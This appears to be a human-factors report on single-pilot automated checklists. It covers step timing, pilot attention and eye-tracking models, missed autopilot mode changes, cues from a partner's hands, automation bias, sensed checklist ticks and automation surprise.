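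The half-second interval used at Delft is too short even for an ideal pilot to check a step. The eyes take a third of a second to begin moving, which leaves less than 0.2 seconds for the rest of the check. It is harder to judge whether the five to ten seconds used at Cranfield are enough. A pilot who is already watching the display might need two seconds to read the switch and two to recall the step, which would fit. A pilot who takes ten seconds to notice that a step is coming would miss it even with a ten-second interval.

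Suppose a checklist has six steps and each takes eight seconds to check. That might be a reasonable time for a busy pilot checking switches with serious consequences. The software announces each step as soon as it has performed the one before. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out the time needed to press stop.

With an interval of five seconds, the software performs the first step at five seconds and the pilot finishes checking it at eight, three seconds too late. By then the second step has been on the display for three seconds, so the pilot finishes checking it six seconds late. The software performs step *k* at 5*k* seconds and the pilot finishes checking it at 8*k* seconds, 3*k* seconds late. If the sixth step shuts down the wrong engine, that engine will have been off for 18 seconds before the pilot realises.

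If the steps run half a second apart, the whole sequence ends after three seconds, before the pilot has finished checking the first step, so the pilot can then check only the result.

| Interval (seconds) | Length of sequence (seconds) | When the pilot finishes the sixth check | Attention used (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 45 seconds after the action | 48 |
| 5 | 30 | 18 seconds after the action | 48 |
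| 10 | 60 | 2 seconds before the action | 48 to 60 |
| 20 | 120 | 12 seconds before the action | 48 to 120 |

The first two rows assume that the pilot keeps checking the steps one by one, even after the software has finished.

### Why a longer wait is not a full cure

Once the interval is longer than the checking time, the pilot finishes every check before the software acts. But the pilot then has to wait, and may spend some of the wait watching the countdown. Let *N* be the number of steps and *w* the share of the waiting time that the pilot spends watching. When *d* is at least *s*, the attention used is

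*N*[*s* + *w*(*d* − *s*)]

If the pilot looks away as soon as each check is done (*w* = 0), six checks take 48 seconds of attention at any interval of eight seconds or more. If the pilot watches every countdown to the end (*w* = 1), the total is 60 seconds at a ten-second interval and 120 seconds at a twenty-second one.

Whether a slower pace helps depends on what the pilot does while waiting. Going from ten seconds to twenty gives a pilot who looks away an extra minute for flying the aircraft, but a pilot who keeps watching gains no free time and is occupied for twice as long. Nobody seems to have measured *w* for an automated checklist. It is probably above zero, because one Cranfield pilot felt drawn to watch during long delays, and pilots in both trials wanted to see whether the software's actions had worked.

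The pilot's free time is also split into gaps between checks. If the steps run ten seconds apart, the pilot in the example has two seconds free after each check, which is too short for most radio calls. Running the steps twenty seconds apart extends each gap to twelve seconds, but the checklist then takes two minutes.

The model treats every check as equally long, but real checks vary a lot. Harris and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the time pilots spent on an instrument was almost as large as the average, even for a single pilot. If checks alternate between seven seconds and one second, and the interval is five seconds, the pilot finishes every seven-second check two seconds late, even though the average check takes only four seconds. Designers therefore need to allow for the slow checks, especially on switches that could do harm.

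The model also assumes that the pilot checks one step at a time. Pilots can check several together, though they may make more mistakes. Haines (1978), in *Preliminary Study of Head-Up Display Assessment Techniques*, used similar slides but asked eight pilots to remember all five values on each slide, without knowing which he would ask for. They took 6.6 to 8.7 seconds per slide, or about 1.3 to 1.7 seconds per value, which is slightly faster than in the later experiment, where pilots had to find only one value. But Haines's pilots answered correctly only 62 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the instrument. A pilot checking a row of switches might do better, since it is easier to spot one in the wrong position than to memorise five readings.

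Some steps may need no individual check, because a mistake would do little harm or the pilot could easily reverse it. If only two of the six steps in the example needed checking, then with a ten-second interval the pilot would spend 16 to 20 seconds checking instead of 48 to 60.

### Checking a computer that decides faster

Bainbridge argued that, for some kinds of automation, people cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply more exact criteria. The operator then cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If designers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis even for that judgement.

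Much of this argument does not apply to a fixed checklist. Pilots can read the list in advance and compare each of the software's actions with a line of text. The software gets ahead of them because its designer chose a short interval between steps, and the designer could choose a longer one. Bainbridge wrote that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, it must work in a way and at a rate they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer can't trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement began. Bainbridge accepted that some failures develop within seconds and need an automatic response, but her example was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft.

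The concern about human judgement is also weaker here. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which restates Bainbridge's argument, says that companies may introduce automation because it is cheaper as well as more reliable. Cost is a large part of the argument for flying with one pilot. The software then replaces a competent second pilot, and the remaining pilot is still competent to overrule it.

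Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly where a checklist branches. With the leaking hot-air duct, software could pick a branch almost instantly. To check that choice, the pilot would have to look at the overheat lights, recall the rule and apply it, which is possible but takes longer than checking a switch. The argument would apply almost in full to software that devised its own steps for a failure no checklist covers, because the pilot would have nothing to compare them with.

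Checking every step can also cancel the benefit of automation. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. An automated checklist could have the same problem. Deciding whether to press a button takes much longer than pressing it, so software that presses the button saves little time if the pilot still has to make the whole decision.

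Sometimes it makes more sense to check the result. Bainbridge preferred that computers monitoring people check the effects of an operator's actions, except where the operator must follow a specific sequence. The same rule seems sensible for pilots monitoring software. A pilot could let the software isolate a leaking hydraulic system and then check the pressures and valves. In an engine shutdown, however, the order of the steps matters, and the pilot has to check beforehand that it is the right engine.

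## Where pilots look while the automation acts

All these checking times assume that the pilot looks at the step. People see fine detail only in a small patch at the centre of their vision, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, so a pilot can't read an altimeter and a checklist at the same moment. Pilots instead monitor the cockpit by sampling it, reading one instrument and then another, and relying on the first not changing much in the meantime. An automated checklist is one more thing to sample, and every look at it leaves less time for everything else.

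### How often a pilot needs to look

In the 1960s the engineering psychologist John Senders used a result from communications theory to work out how often a person needs to look at an instrument. If a signal contains no frequency higher than *f* cycles per second, 2*f* evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. If a needle takes at least ten seconds to swing up and back, *f* is 0.1, and the pilot needs to read it every five seconds. If the needle moves twice as fast, the pilot needs to read it every two and a half seconds. Senders found that people watching a set of dials looked more often at the faster ones, though they looked at slow dials more often than the theory required and at fast ones less often.

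Checklist switches fit this theory badly. A hydraulic pump switch may stay in one position for an entire flight, so a pilot who samples by habit hardly ever looks at it. Once the software starts, something on the panel changes every few seconds. The pilot has to look at least once between steps to see each change before the next one.

The faster the checklist runs, the larger the share of the pilot's looks this takes. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) modelled how pilots notice events and assumed two looks a second, the rate that best fit earlier data. At that rate, giving each step one look would take every look the pilot has if the steps were half a second apart, one in ten if they were five seconds apart, and one in twenty if they were ten seconds apart. Looking at both the display and the switch would double those shares. The real shares are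 higher still, because finding and reading a switch takes longer than half a second.

### What draws the eye

Pilots don't sample by rate of change alone. Wickens and colleagues use a model called SEEV, which scores each place a pilot might look on salience, effort, expectancy and value:

attraction = α × salience − β × effort + γ × expectancy + δ × value

The Greek letters are weights. Salience is how much the place stands out from its surroundings. Effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to it, which grows with distance. Expectancy is the chance of finding something new there, and it draws on Senders's point about fast-changing instruments. Value is the priority of the pilot's task multiplied by the information's relevance to it.

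Suppose a lone pilot is descending after an engine failure while an automated checklist counts down on a separate display. The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 to 1. All four weights are 1, and the pilot looks at each place in proportion to its total score.

| Place to look | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 34% |
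| Speed | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Checklist countdown | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 36% |

The countdown gets the most looks even though it matters least, because its digits change every second. If the display showed the next step without a timer, its salience might drop to 0.2 and its expectancy to 0.1, which would cut its share of looks to 16 per cent and raise altitude's to 45 per cent. The changing digits don't show whether the software has picked the right engine, yet they more than double the looks at the checklist. This could be why one Cranfield pilot felt drawn to watch during long delays.

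The switch would score poorly because it may be on the overhead panel and doesn't change until the countdown ends. A pilot could therefore follow the timer closely and still hardly look at the switch that is about to move.

SEEV describes scanning in realistic simulators fairly well. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and where pilots looked in an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. But a researcher has to choose the scores for each display, which would take a lot of guesswork for a checklist countdown.

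The SEEV model is less accurate at predicting whether pilots notice unexpected events. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 sets of results from flight simulators and found that pilots missed 32 per cent of unexpected events on average. They missed 39 per cent of those inside the cockpit, such as a warning light, and 29 per cent of those outside, such as an aircraft on the runway. A version of SEEV came within 14 percentage points of the observed miss rate in each of six conditions.

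To the researchers' surprise, pilots missed 41 per cent of events inside the cockpit both when the event was the first thing to go wrong in the experiment and when it came later, after they had reason to expect trouble. Other differences between the experiments may have hidden a benefit from expecting trouble, but the result is still a reason to doubt that pilots will catch a mistaken checklist step just because their training has warned them that the software can err.

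Wickens and colleagues also used the model to predict what a single pilot would miss outside the window. A pilot watching a traffic display to keep clear of other aircraft would miss 52 per cent of surprising events, rising to 83 per cent if the pilot also had to deal with an engine failure. They represented the mental demands of the failure by narrowing the simulated pilot's attention, so the size of the increase depends on how much narrowing they assumed.

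### Mode changes that pilots missed

Research on autopilot modes provides the closest thing to eye-tracking data on automated checklist steps. A mode sets the automation's task, such as holding an altitude or following a planned descent. Modes can change without pilot action, and often the only direct sign is a few letters at the top of the main flight display. As with an automated checklist step, the pilot has to notice that the automation has done something and judge whether it was right.

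Nadine Sarter, Randy Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of this in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) had already described the design. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, half of them captains, each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator, with an experimenter in the other pilot's role. The flight included a runway change, new altitude restrictions and other events that forced the pilots to manage the automation. Three times, the researchers also made the display show a mode that did not belong in that phase of flight, while the aircraft continued to fly normally. Two of these false modes concerned the aircraft's vertical path and one the autothrottle.

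According to the summary in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), the pilots spent only 2.5 per cent of their time looking at the mode display. Their glances at it averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen. They therefore looked at it about once every 16 seconds. If a pilot looked at an automated checklist that rarely and the steps ran five seconds apart, most steps would run without a glance from the pilot.

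Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each false mode, on at least 30 occasions in total, but only one pilot, early in the descent, realised that a mode was wrong. More time might have led more pilots to look, but it would not have helped those who looked and saw nothing wrong. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens attributed some of the failures to gaps in the pilots' understanding of complicated modes.

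The test was hard on the pilots in that the false modes did not affect altitude, speed or the other signs of the aircraft's behavior that they mostly relied on. They would probably have noticed a wrong mode that made the aircraft climb. But watching these signs offers less protection with a checklist, because a step such as closing a valve or switching off a pump may not affect the flight instruments.

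Sarter also reports an experiment that tracked whether and when pilots looked at 418 mode changes. Pilots looked at 47 per cent within ten seconds and another 13 per cent within twenty. They never looked at the other 40 per cent. If pilots responded to checklist steps the same way, lengthening the interval between steps from ten seconds to twenty would raise the share they saw before the next step from 47 to 60 per cent, a modest gain for a checklist that takes twice as long. A countdown should work better, because it begins before the change and gives the pilot a reason to look.

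Making a change more conspicuous doesn't ensure that pilots notice it either. Boeing aircraft briefly draw a green box around a new mode, yet the company's researchers found that pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of changes, according to AeroSafety World (2008). Steelman, McCarley and Wickens make the general point in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that people can miss even a salient alert, because noticing it also depends on what they are doing and what else is on the display. A checklist line that turns white or green is the same kind of signal as the green box.

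### Two sets of eyes

A second pilot makes it more likely that someone will see a mode change. In the experiment with 418 mode changes, pilots flying looked at 56 per cent of them and pilots monitoring at 65 per cent. If the two pilots looked independently, both would miss the same change only about 15 per cent of the time. The true figure may be higher, because two pilots tend to look at the same things. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, recorded the gaze of 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked less at the attitude instrument and more at the navigation display. The pilot monitoring made the same shift instead of compensating for it.

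In a NASA experiment by Dill and Young, which Sarter also reviews, the pilot flying looked at the mode display about every 9.5 seconds and the pilot monitoring about every 4.1 seconds. These crews looked much more often than the pilots in the 2007 study, perhaps because they flew only approaches, some with equipment failures or unexpected clearances. The difference between the two roles matters more here, because a cockpit with one pilot loses the person who watches the automation most closely, and the remaining pilot still has to fly.

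A failure also changes where pilots look. Sarter describes an experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues in which Airbus A320 pilots knew that something was about to go wrong and had to find out what. They looked more at the display of faults and checklists, and less at the flight and navigation displays. Crews that scanned more widely and in a more structured way found the fault, a fuel leak, faster and dealt with it more accurately. A countdown on the fault display would draw pilots' eyes to a display they already tend to look at more during a failure.

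### Looking without taking it in

Eye tracking can show whether a pilot looked at a step, but not whether the pilot understood it. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* argues this from the 2007 results, and adds that people can be aware of things they have not looked at directly. Researchers therefore also need to ask pilots what they know or observe what they do with the controls.

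Pilots may remember an indication better when they look at it longer, but the evidence is limited. Sarter cites work by Diez and colleagues, who interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked them what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude and speed well but did poorly on modes. They tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they remembered correctly. If that holds more widely, the 0.40-second glances at the mode display may often have been too short for pilots to remember what they saw. Sarter points out that the glances may instead have been short because a short label takes less time to read.

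Some researchers hope a cockpit assistant could follow the pilots' gaze and adjust its help, for example by taking over the radio if the pilot flying seemed overloaded. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a recent experiment in which a computer model used gaze data to tell which member of a two-person crew was flying, with 97 per cent accuracy. But it is much easier to tell which job a pilot is doing than whether the pilot has understood a step. Software that waited for a pilot to look at a switch would have accepted the 10 to 12 pilots who looked at each false mode in the 2007 study.

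### What a partner's hands reveal

Pilots in an ordinary cockpit can see each other's hands, so they don't have to rely on displays to learn that a switch is about to move. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, calls this consequential communication. A pilot reaches for a switch only to operate it, but the reach also shows the other pilot which switch is about to change.

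A pilot's reach for a switch warns the other pilot before the switch moves, much as a countdown does. But the reach draws attention to the switch, whereas a timer draws it to a display. People also detect motion at the edge of their vision more easily than a change of colour or shape. A pilot who isn't sure of a switch may pause with a hand near it, which gives the other pilot time to object.

Segal tested whether pilots make use of this by analysing videos of 12 airline crews from an earlier NASA checklist experiment. Four crews used a paper checklist, four used an electronic one that required them to touch every item, and four used an electronic version that detected completed items, so the pilots had to touch only the rest. None of the checklists operated the aircraft's systems. Three observers watched the recordings together and noted when one pilot touched the checklist display and when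 the other turned to look at it.

In nine of the 12 crews, a look followed a touch more often than chance would explain. Segal also measured how much of the time the pilot flying spent looking at the partner's display overlapped with the partner working on it. The share was 12.5 per cent with paper, 60 per cent with the manual electronic checklist and 72 per cent with the automatic one. Some increase was inevitable because pilots with electronic checklists used the display about three times as much as those with paper, but the overlap rose about fivefold. Segal concluded that the visible movement had prompted the looks.

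Segal acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because the electronic crews also had more to look at. Their checklists shared a screen with the controls for the aircraft's systems, while the paper crews' screen showed only the controls. The cameras sat behind the pilots and picked up only looks with a clear turn of the head. These looks took up just 2.4 per cent of the flight, though the observers did not count looks at the overhead panel or at the controls between the seats.

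Segal found no link between the amount of visible activity and an expert's ratings of the crews. The study is good evidence that pilots watch each other's hands, but not that this makes them fly more safely. Watching can even do harm. Segal quotes a report from a pilot who was checking the captain's hand on each control during an engine shutdown while the crew flew past their airport. They landed at the wrong one.

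In another report, a warning horn sounded at 35,000 feet because the cabin was losing pressure. Before the captain could silence it, the first officer had closed the throttles, extended the speed brakes and started an emergency descent. The captain could see what the first officer was doing and could infer the reason from the horn, but had no time to discuss whether this was the right procedure. An action can therefore come too fast for a colleague to judge, even when it is visible and a person performs it according to procedure.

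Automation can remove the visible action altogether. In a 1994 thought experiment about future controls, Segal imagined an aircraft that pilots could control by thought alone. A copilot would see no reach or switch movement, only the aircraft's response, when it would be too late to prevent a mistake. Software that closes a valve with an electronic command puts a supervising pilot in much the same position. Since there is no hand movement to see, the display has to show the action, and the pilot has to be looking at it.

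A pilot can often tell from a colleague's movement whether a switch is going up or down, or whether a knob is turning. Touchscreens weaken this cue even when a person operates the system because, as Segal notes, switching a system on looks the same as switching it off.

### Sparing the eyes

Moving controls and sounds can alert a pilot who is looking elsewhere. In an abandoned landing described in one of Segal's reports, nobody had to announce that the captain had applied power, because the crew could see the levers forward, hear the engines and feel the acceleration. But they had far fewer cues when the first officer moved the flap lever, apparently to the wrong position. The nose rose to more than 35 degrees and the speed fell to about 80 knots before the flight engineer raised the flaps.

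Thrust levers that move by themselves, like those at Cranfield, could give a pilot some of the information that comes from seeing a partner's hand move. They are large, close to the pilot and specific to one engine, so a pilot may notice the wrong one moving without reading anything. But most checklist controls are small switches and buttons, many of them overhead and out of view. A lever also moves only as the action happens, so it gives less warning than a hand reaching for the control. To give the same warning, the lever would have to move slowly or the software would have to announce the movement first.

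Sound works wherever the pilot is looking, but its usefulness depends heavily on pace. A tone can signal that something has moved, but not what. Speech can name the control but takes longer. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a six-word announcement takes 2.4 seconds. With half a second between steps, the software would perform four steps before the first announcement ended. With five seconds between steps, announcements would take up nearly half of the checklist's running time, and with ten seconds, about a quarter.

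Frequent spoken announcements leave little time for the radio. If the software made a 2.4-second announcement every five seconds, an eight-second exchange with air traffic control would overlap with at least two of them. At ten-second intervals, it would still overlap with at least one. The pilots at Cranfield feared this kind of clash. Segal also cites a study by Linde and Shively of police helicopter crews, who stopped almost all talk unrelated to the mission when they were busy. Linde and Shively concluded that designers of voice systems should not assume that speech is unaffected by workload. An automated checklist would tend to make the most announcements during a failure, when the crew has the least attention to spare for listening.

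Pilots can also miss speech or misunderstand sounds. In another of Segal's reports, a captain worried about a light aircraft ahead during takeoff did not take in the first officer's speed calls. The first officer then adjusted the trim, which set off a warning horn. The captain, who had not noticed the adjustment, misunderstood the horn and began to abandon the takeoff, although the aircraft was already going too fast to stop. The two other crew members knew why the horn had sounded and told the captain to continue. A pilot alone with an automated checklist would have nobody to explain what a sound meant.

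## Why a completed tick can replace a look at the system

On a sensed electronic checklist, a line turns green when the aircraft registers that the step is complete. The pilot can check the step by reading that line, or by looking at the switch and the gauges to see what the system is doing. Reading the line is quicker and nearly always good enough, but the aircraft can be in the wrong state even when the line is correctly green.

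### What a tick can confirm

Suppose software switches off a pump to isolate a leaking hydraulic system, and the checklist line turns green. A sensor on the switch shows that the switch has moved, and one that measures the pump's output shows that the pump has stopped, but neither shows whether it was the right pump to switch off. If software runs the shutdown checklist on a healthy engine, all the sensed lines will still turn green, because the software will have completed every step.

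*Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) lists four kinds of mistake that the NASA researchers Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani wanted electronic checklists to reduce. In three of them, pilots skip an item because they lose their place, get interrupted, or put the item off and forget to return to it. In the fourth, a pilot reports an item as done when it isn't. Any display that tracks completed lines helps with the first three, but it helps with the fourth only if it senses the right part of the aircraft's state.

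### Three checklists and a bird strike

Palmer and Degani ran the NASA simulator experiment whose videos Segal later used to study how pilots watch each other's hands. They wanted to compare the two electronic checklists with paper. After a day of training, the 12 crews flew a series of short flights.

In the manual version, when the pilot touched a line, it turned green if the item was complete and amber if it was not. The automatic version checked the roughly 70 per cent of items it could sense as soon as the pilot opened the list, so the completed ones were green from the start. Both versions could detect a wrong flap setting, but only the manual one made the pilot stop at every line.

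Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, reported evidence of a "potential down-side" to a checklist that fully duplicates the pilots' monitoring. Myers cites them as warning that pilots who depend too much on such a system can lose situation awareness. The sensors, which the designer may think of as a second check, become the only check if the pilot stops looking because the sensors are there.

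The clearest difference between the groups came on the last flight, when the aircraft hit birds just after takeoff. A fire warning came on for nine seconds, but there was no other sign of fire. Both engines had lost performance, but the right one was much worse and produced very little thrust, so a crew that shut down the left engine would lose the better one.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, examined how the crews decided what to do. Segal reports their counts along with ratings from an experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit on every flight:

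| | Paper | Manual electronic | Automatic electronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews that shut down an engine | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Communication and decisions (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.83 | 4.3 |
| Workload management (out of 5) | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| Checklists, procedures and handling (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

One of the three automatic crews restarted the engine immediately. Crews with more automatic checklists discussed fewer pieces of information, and crews that kept both engines running discussed more about the state of the aircraft. Segal found that all three groups talked roughly equally often, although some of the extra talk in the automated cockpits during the emergency may, Segal suggests, have been about the automation.

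Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its display of the aircraft's state instead of on the aircraft's systems. They thought working from memory had the same effect. On their account, the danger comes from anything, computerized or not, that lets a crew get through the steps without stopping to look.

The evidence for this is thin. Five of the eight electronic crews shut down an engine, compared with one of the four paper crews. If the checklist made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 27 per cent of the time. The observer in the cockpit also rated the automatic crews highest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they made the worst decisions. Segal adds that a quick return to the airport was arguably the best response, and five of the six fastest crews to land had electronic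 checklists.

The engine decision also depended on diagnosis. No crew shut down the left engine because a line had wrongly turned green. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think automatic checklists make crews less curious about the aircraft, but it doesn't show a pilot accepting a tick instead of looking at a particular switch.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. For example, a pilot may not notice that a pump is still running because nothing on the checklist is amber. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it, or even though other instruments contradict it. A pilot makes this kind of error by letting software shut down an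 engine because the checklist calls for it, when the engine instruments show that it is healthy.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Some also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

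The eight trials included 100 events in total. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six.

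The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. It alerted them to 94 per cent of events, but they put the figure at about 81 per cent. Excessive faith in the aid therefore does not explain their reliance very well. A pilot who says that the software can't be trusted may still behave as though it can.

Lack of time doesn't explain it either, at least for the gauges. For both groups, a gauge that went into the red stayed there for ten seconds unless the student responded, and students without the aid hardly ever missed one of the six events. Most likely the students with the aid had stopped scanning the gauges and were waiting for a message.

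The aid still helped overall. Students who had it averaged 88.7 correct responses over the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the events where the aid was right, the two groups responded correctly 94 and 82 per cent of the time. The aid was therefore worth having for a task in which all mistakes are equally serious, but on a checklist, one mistake with an engine could outweigh many small improvements.

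The participants were students using a joystick, and their aid failed in 12 of 100 events. Airline pilots are far better trained, and a certified checklist should fail much less often. But the lower failure rate may not help, because a pilot who has seen thousands of correct ticks has even less reason to check the system after the next one.

### Answering without looking

Crews were skipping the look long before software could check items for them. When one pilot reads out an item and the other answers "set", the answer works much like a tick. It signals that the crew can move on, but it is reliable only if the pilot who answered actually looked.

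*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines, which Ben Berman, an airline pilot, observed from the cockpit's spare seat. He recorded 899 deviations from written procedure, including small ones, of which 194 involved checklists. In 43 cases a pilot answered without looking at the item, answered before looking, or gave the answer the checklist called for when the item was not set that way. One first officer never looked up from the card to check the overhead panel. One captain answered "On" for a supply of compressed air that was off.

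Such lapses were rare compared with the number of chances to make them. One airline's checklists had 197 items to call out and answer, and Dismukes and Berman put the overall error rate at probably well under one per cent. Berman also had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, so he could have missed a quick glance or thought a pilot had looked at an item when the pilot was looking at something else.

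Dismukes and Berman suggest several explanations, which they call somewhat speculative. A pilot may remember setting the switch a moment ago, or may confuse that memory with one from an earlier flight. A pilot may also look at the switch and see it in its usual position when it is actually in another. They think this is more likely when the pilot is rushing and looks only briefly. This explanation would fit the eye-tracking study in which pilots looked at false autopilot modes and saw nothing wrong.

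The most common monitoring lapse observed is a small example of pilots relying on an automated signal instead of making their own check. As an aircraft nears its assigned altitude, one pilot is supposed to call out "1,000 feet to go". A chime sounds at about the same moment. About a third of the time, pilots missed the call or made it only after the chime had prompted them. The call is meant to be independent of the automation, because the chime may never sound if someone has set the automation wrongly. A pilot who waits for the chime loses that protection, though on most flights this has no consequences.

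Crews or others corrected only 14 per cent of the checklist deviations, and just one of the 113 cases in which a pilot omitted a required verification. Dismukes and Berman could not tell whether the other pilot failed to notice the rest or noticed and said nothing. Either way, the standard that two-pilot crews set for automated checklists is lower than their procedures suggest.

In 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual instead of automatic. Investigators concluded that the pilots had missed the setting in their preflight procedures and again on two checklists. The crew lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died when it ran out of fuel. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes how easily a pilot can give a false impression of having checked. In its hypothetical example,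 a pilot glances at an air panel with six switches and two rotary selectors. When the first officer calls "Pressurization?", the pilot looks at one of the selectors and answers "Set".

### What sensed checklists prevent

The best argument for the tick is that it comes from a sensor, which does not get bored or answer from memory as a pilot can. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

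Boeing designed the 777's electronic checklist to prevent this sort of mistake. The display moves a box to the next incomplete item, keeps the crew's place during interruptions, and shows "checklist complete" only when every item is done. If the pilot moves the wrong switch, the sensed line stays white.

In *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, Boorman (2001) estimated how many accidents an electronic checklist might have prevented. He and a Boeing colleague reviewed 81 accidents involving two-pilot jets since late 1978. For each one, they estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error and the probability that, given such an error, an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two probabilities for each accident and added up the results. For example, an accident with a 60 per cent chance of a checklist error and a 50 per cent chance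 of prevention would count as 0.3 of an accident.

The estimated number of accidents prevented was 8.3 for a basic electronic checklist with no sensors, 15.2 for the 777 system, and 19.5 for a version that also warned crews about an unfinished takeoff or landing checklist. The sensors and the automatic choice of checklist thus nearly doubled the estimated benefit.

One of Boorman's examples is the 1987 crash in Detroit that killed 154 people on board and two on the ground. The crew skipped the taxi checklist, went on to the next one and took off without setting the flaps. The 777 system would have displayed the skipped checklist first and shown the flaps item as incomplete. Relying on a tick would probably not have left those pilots worse off.

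The totals are much less certain than the example. Boorman acknowledges that he and his colleague were "not unbiased", since both worked on Boeing's electronic checklist, and that nobody had tested their probability estimates. The method also counts accidents that the checklist might have prevented but can't count any that it might cause, because the aircraft in the accidents studied did not have one. Myers mentions an unpublished simulator study that also favoured the electronic checklist, with 46 per cent fewer errors than with paper, but that study came from Boeing too.

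Even if Boorman's figures are right, they apply to a checklist that checks the pilot's actions. On a 777 the pilot moves the switch and the aircraft checks the result, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. When software moves the switch, the sensor can still detect a stuck switch, but it can no longer catch a wrong choice, because the same software selects the switch and sets which position counts as correct. Only the pilot can then check the choice independently, and a column of green lines gives the pilot little reason to do so.

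US regulators saw a milder version of this problem in 1996, when pilots still moved all the switches. According to Myers, the FAA advised that crews might need to call out some items on an electronic checklist so that both pilots knew the state of the aircraft. One first officer on Berman's flights drew both pilots' attention to the switches by pointing to each overhead item while calling it out, which, like the FAA's callouts, slows the checklist down.

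### How pace could make the problem worse

A fast checklist encourages pilots to rely on the tick because reading a line takes less time than checking a system. Suppose a pilot needs half a second to read a green line and four seconds to look at the switch and the gauge that shows its effect. Six steps would take three seconds to read or 24 seconds to check. If the steps run five seconds apart, the sequence lasts 30 seconds and the pilot has time for either. If they run half a second apart, it lasts three seconds and the pilot can keep up only by reading the lines.

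The pilot could still check the systems afterwards, but by then the display shows everything as complete. The Delft prototype went further and hid the automated steps. Its pilots asked for more feedback, so they still cared what the software did, but a tired pilot with a radio call to answer might be less conscientious.

Some systems also respond slowly. If hydraulic pressure takes several seconds to fall after a pump stops, a pilot who checks the gauge half a second later will see a normal reading, although the switch sensor has already turned the checklist line green. When steps run that fast, the green line is the only evidence the pilot can get before the next step, and the gauge may even be misleading.

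Slower software would give pilots time to look properly, but they might still not do so. Skitka's students had ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red and often missed it when the automated aid didn't alert them. Crews in the NASA simulator worked through their checklists at their own speed, yet the group with the automatic checklist still discussed the least information. They also finished the after-engine-start checklist significantly faster than the others. Pilots may hurry when most of the lines are already green, even without a time limit.

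No published study appears to have measured whether a faster automated checklist makes pilots more likely to accept a tick without looking at the system. The NASA experiment compared types of checklist, so it can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of having fewer lines to acknowledge. A direct test would run the same checklist at two speeds, show a valve as closed while it was still open, and count how many pilots noticed.

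## How unannounced sequences cause automation surprise

A pilot who accepts a green checklist line without checking the system may misjudge the aircraft's state for some time, often until the automation does something the pilot did not expect or cannot explain. Researchers call that moment an automation surprise. Nearly all the research on it concerns autopilots and flight computers, so applying it to checklists takes some inference.

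### "What is it doing now?"

In the 1980s, airlines began flying aircraft whose computers could follow a programmed route for most of a flight. Earl Wiener observed that pilots of these aircraft kept asking what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. The NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) lists accidents in which the automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.

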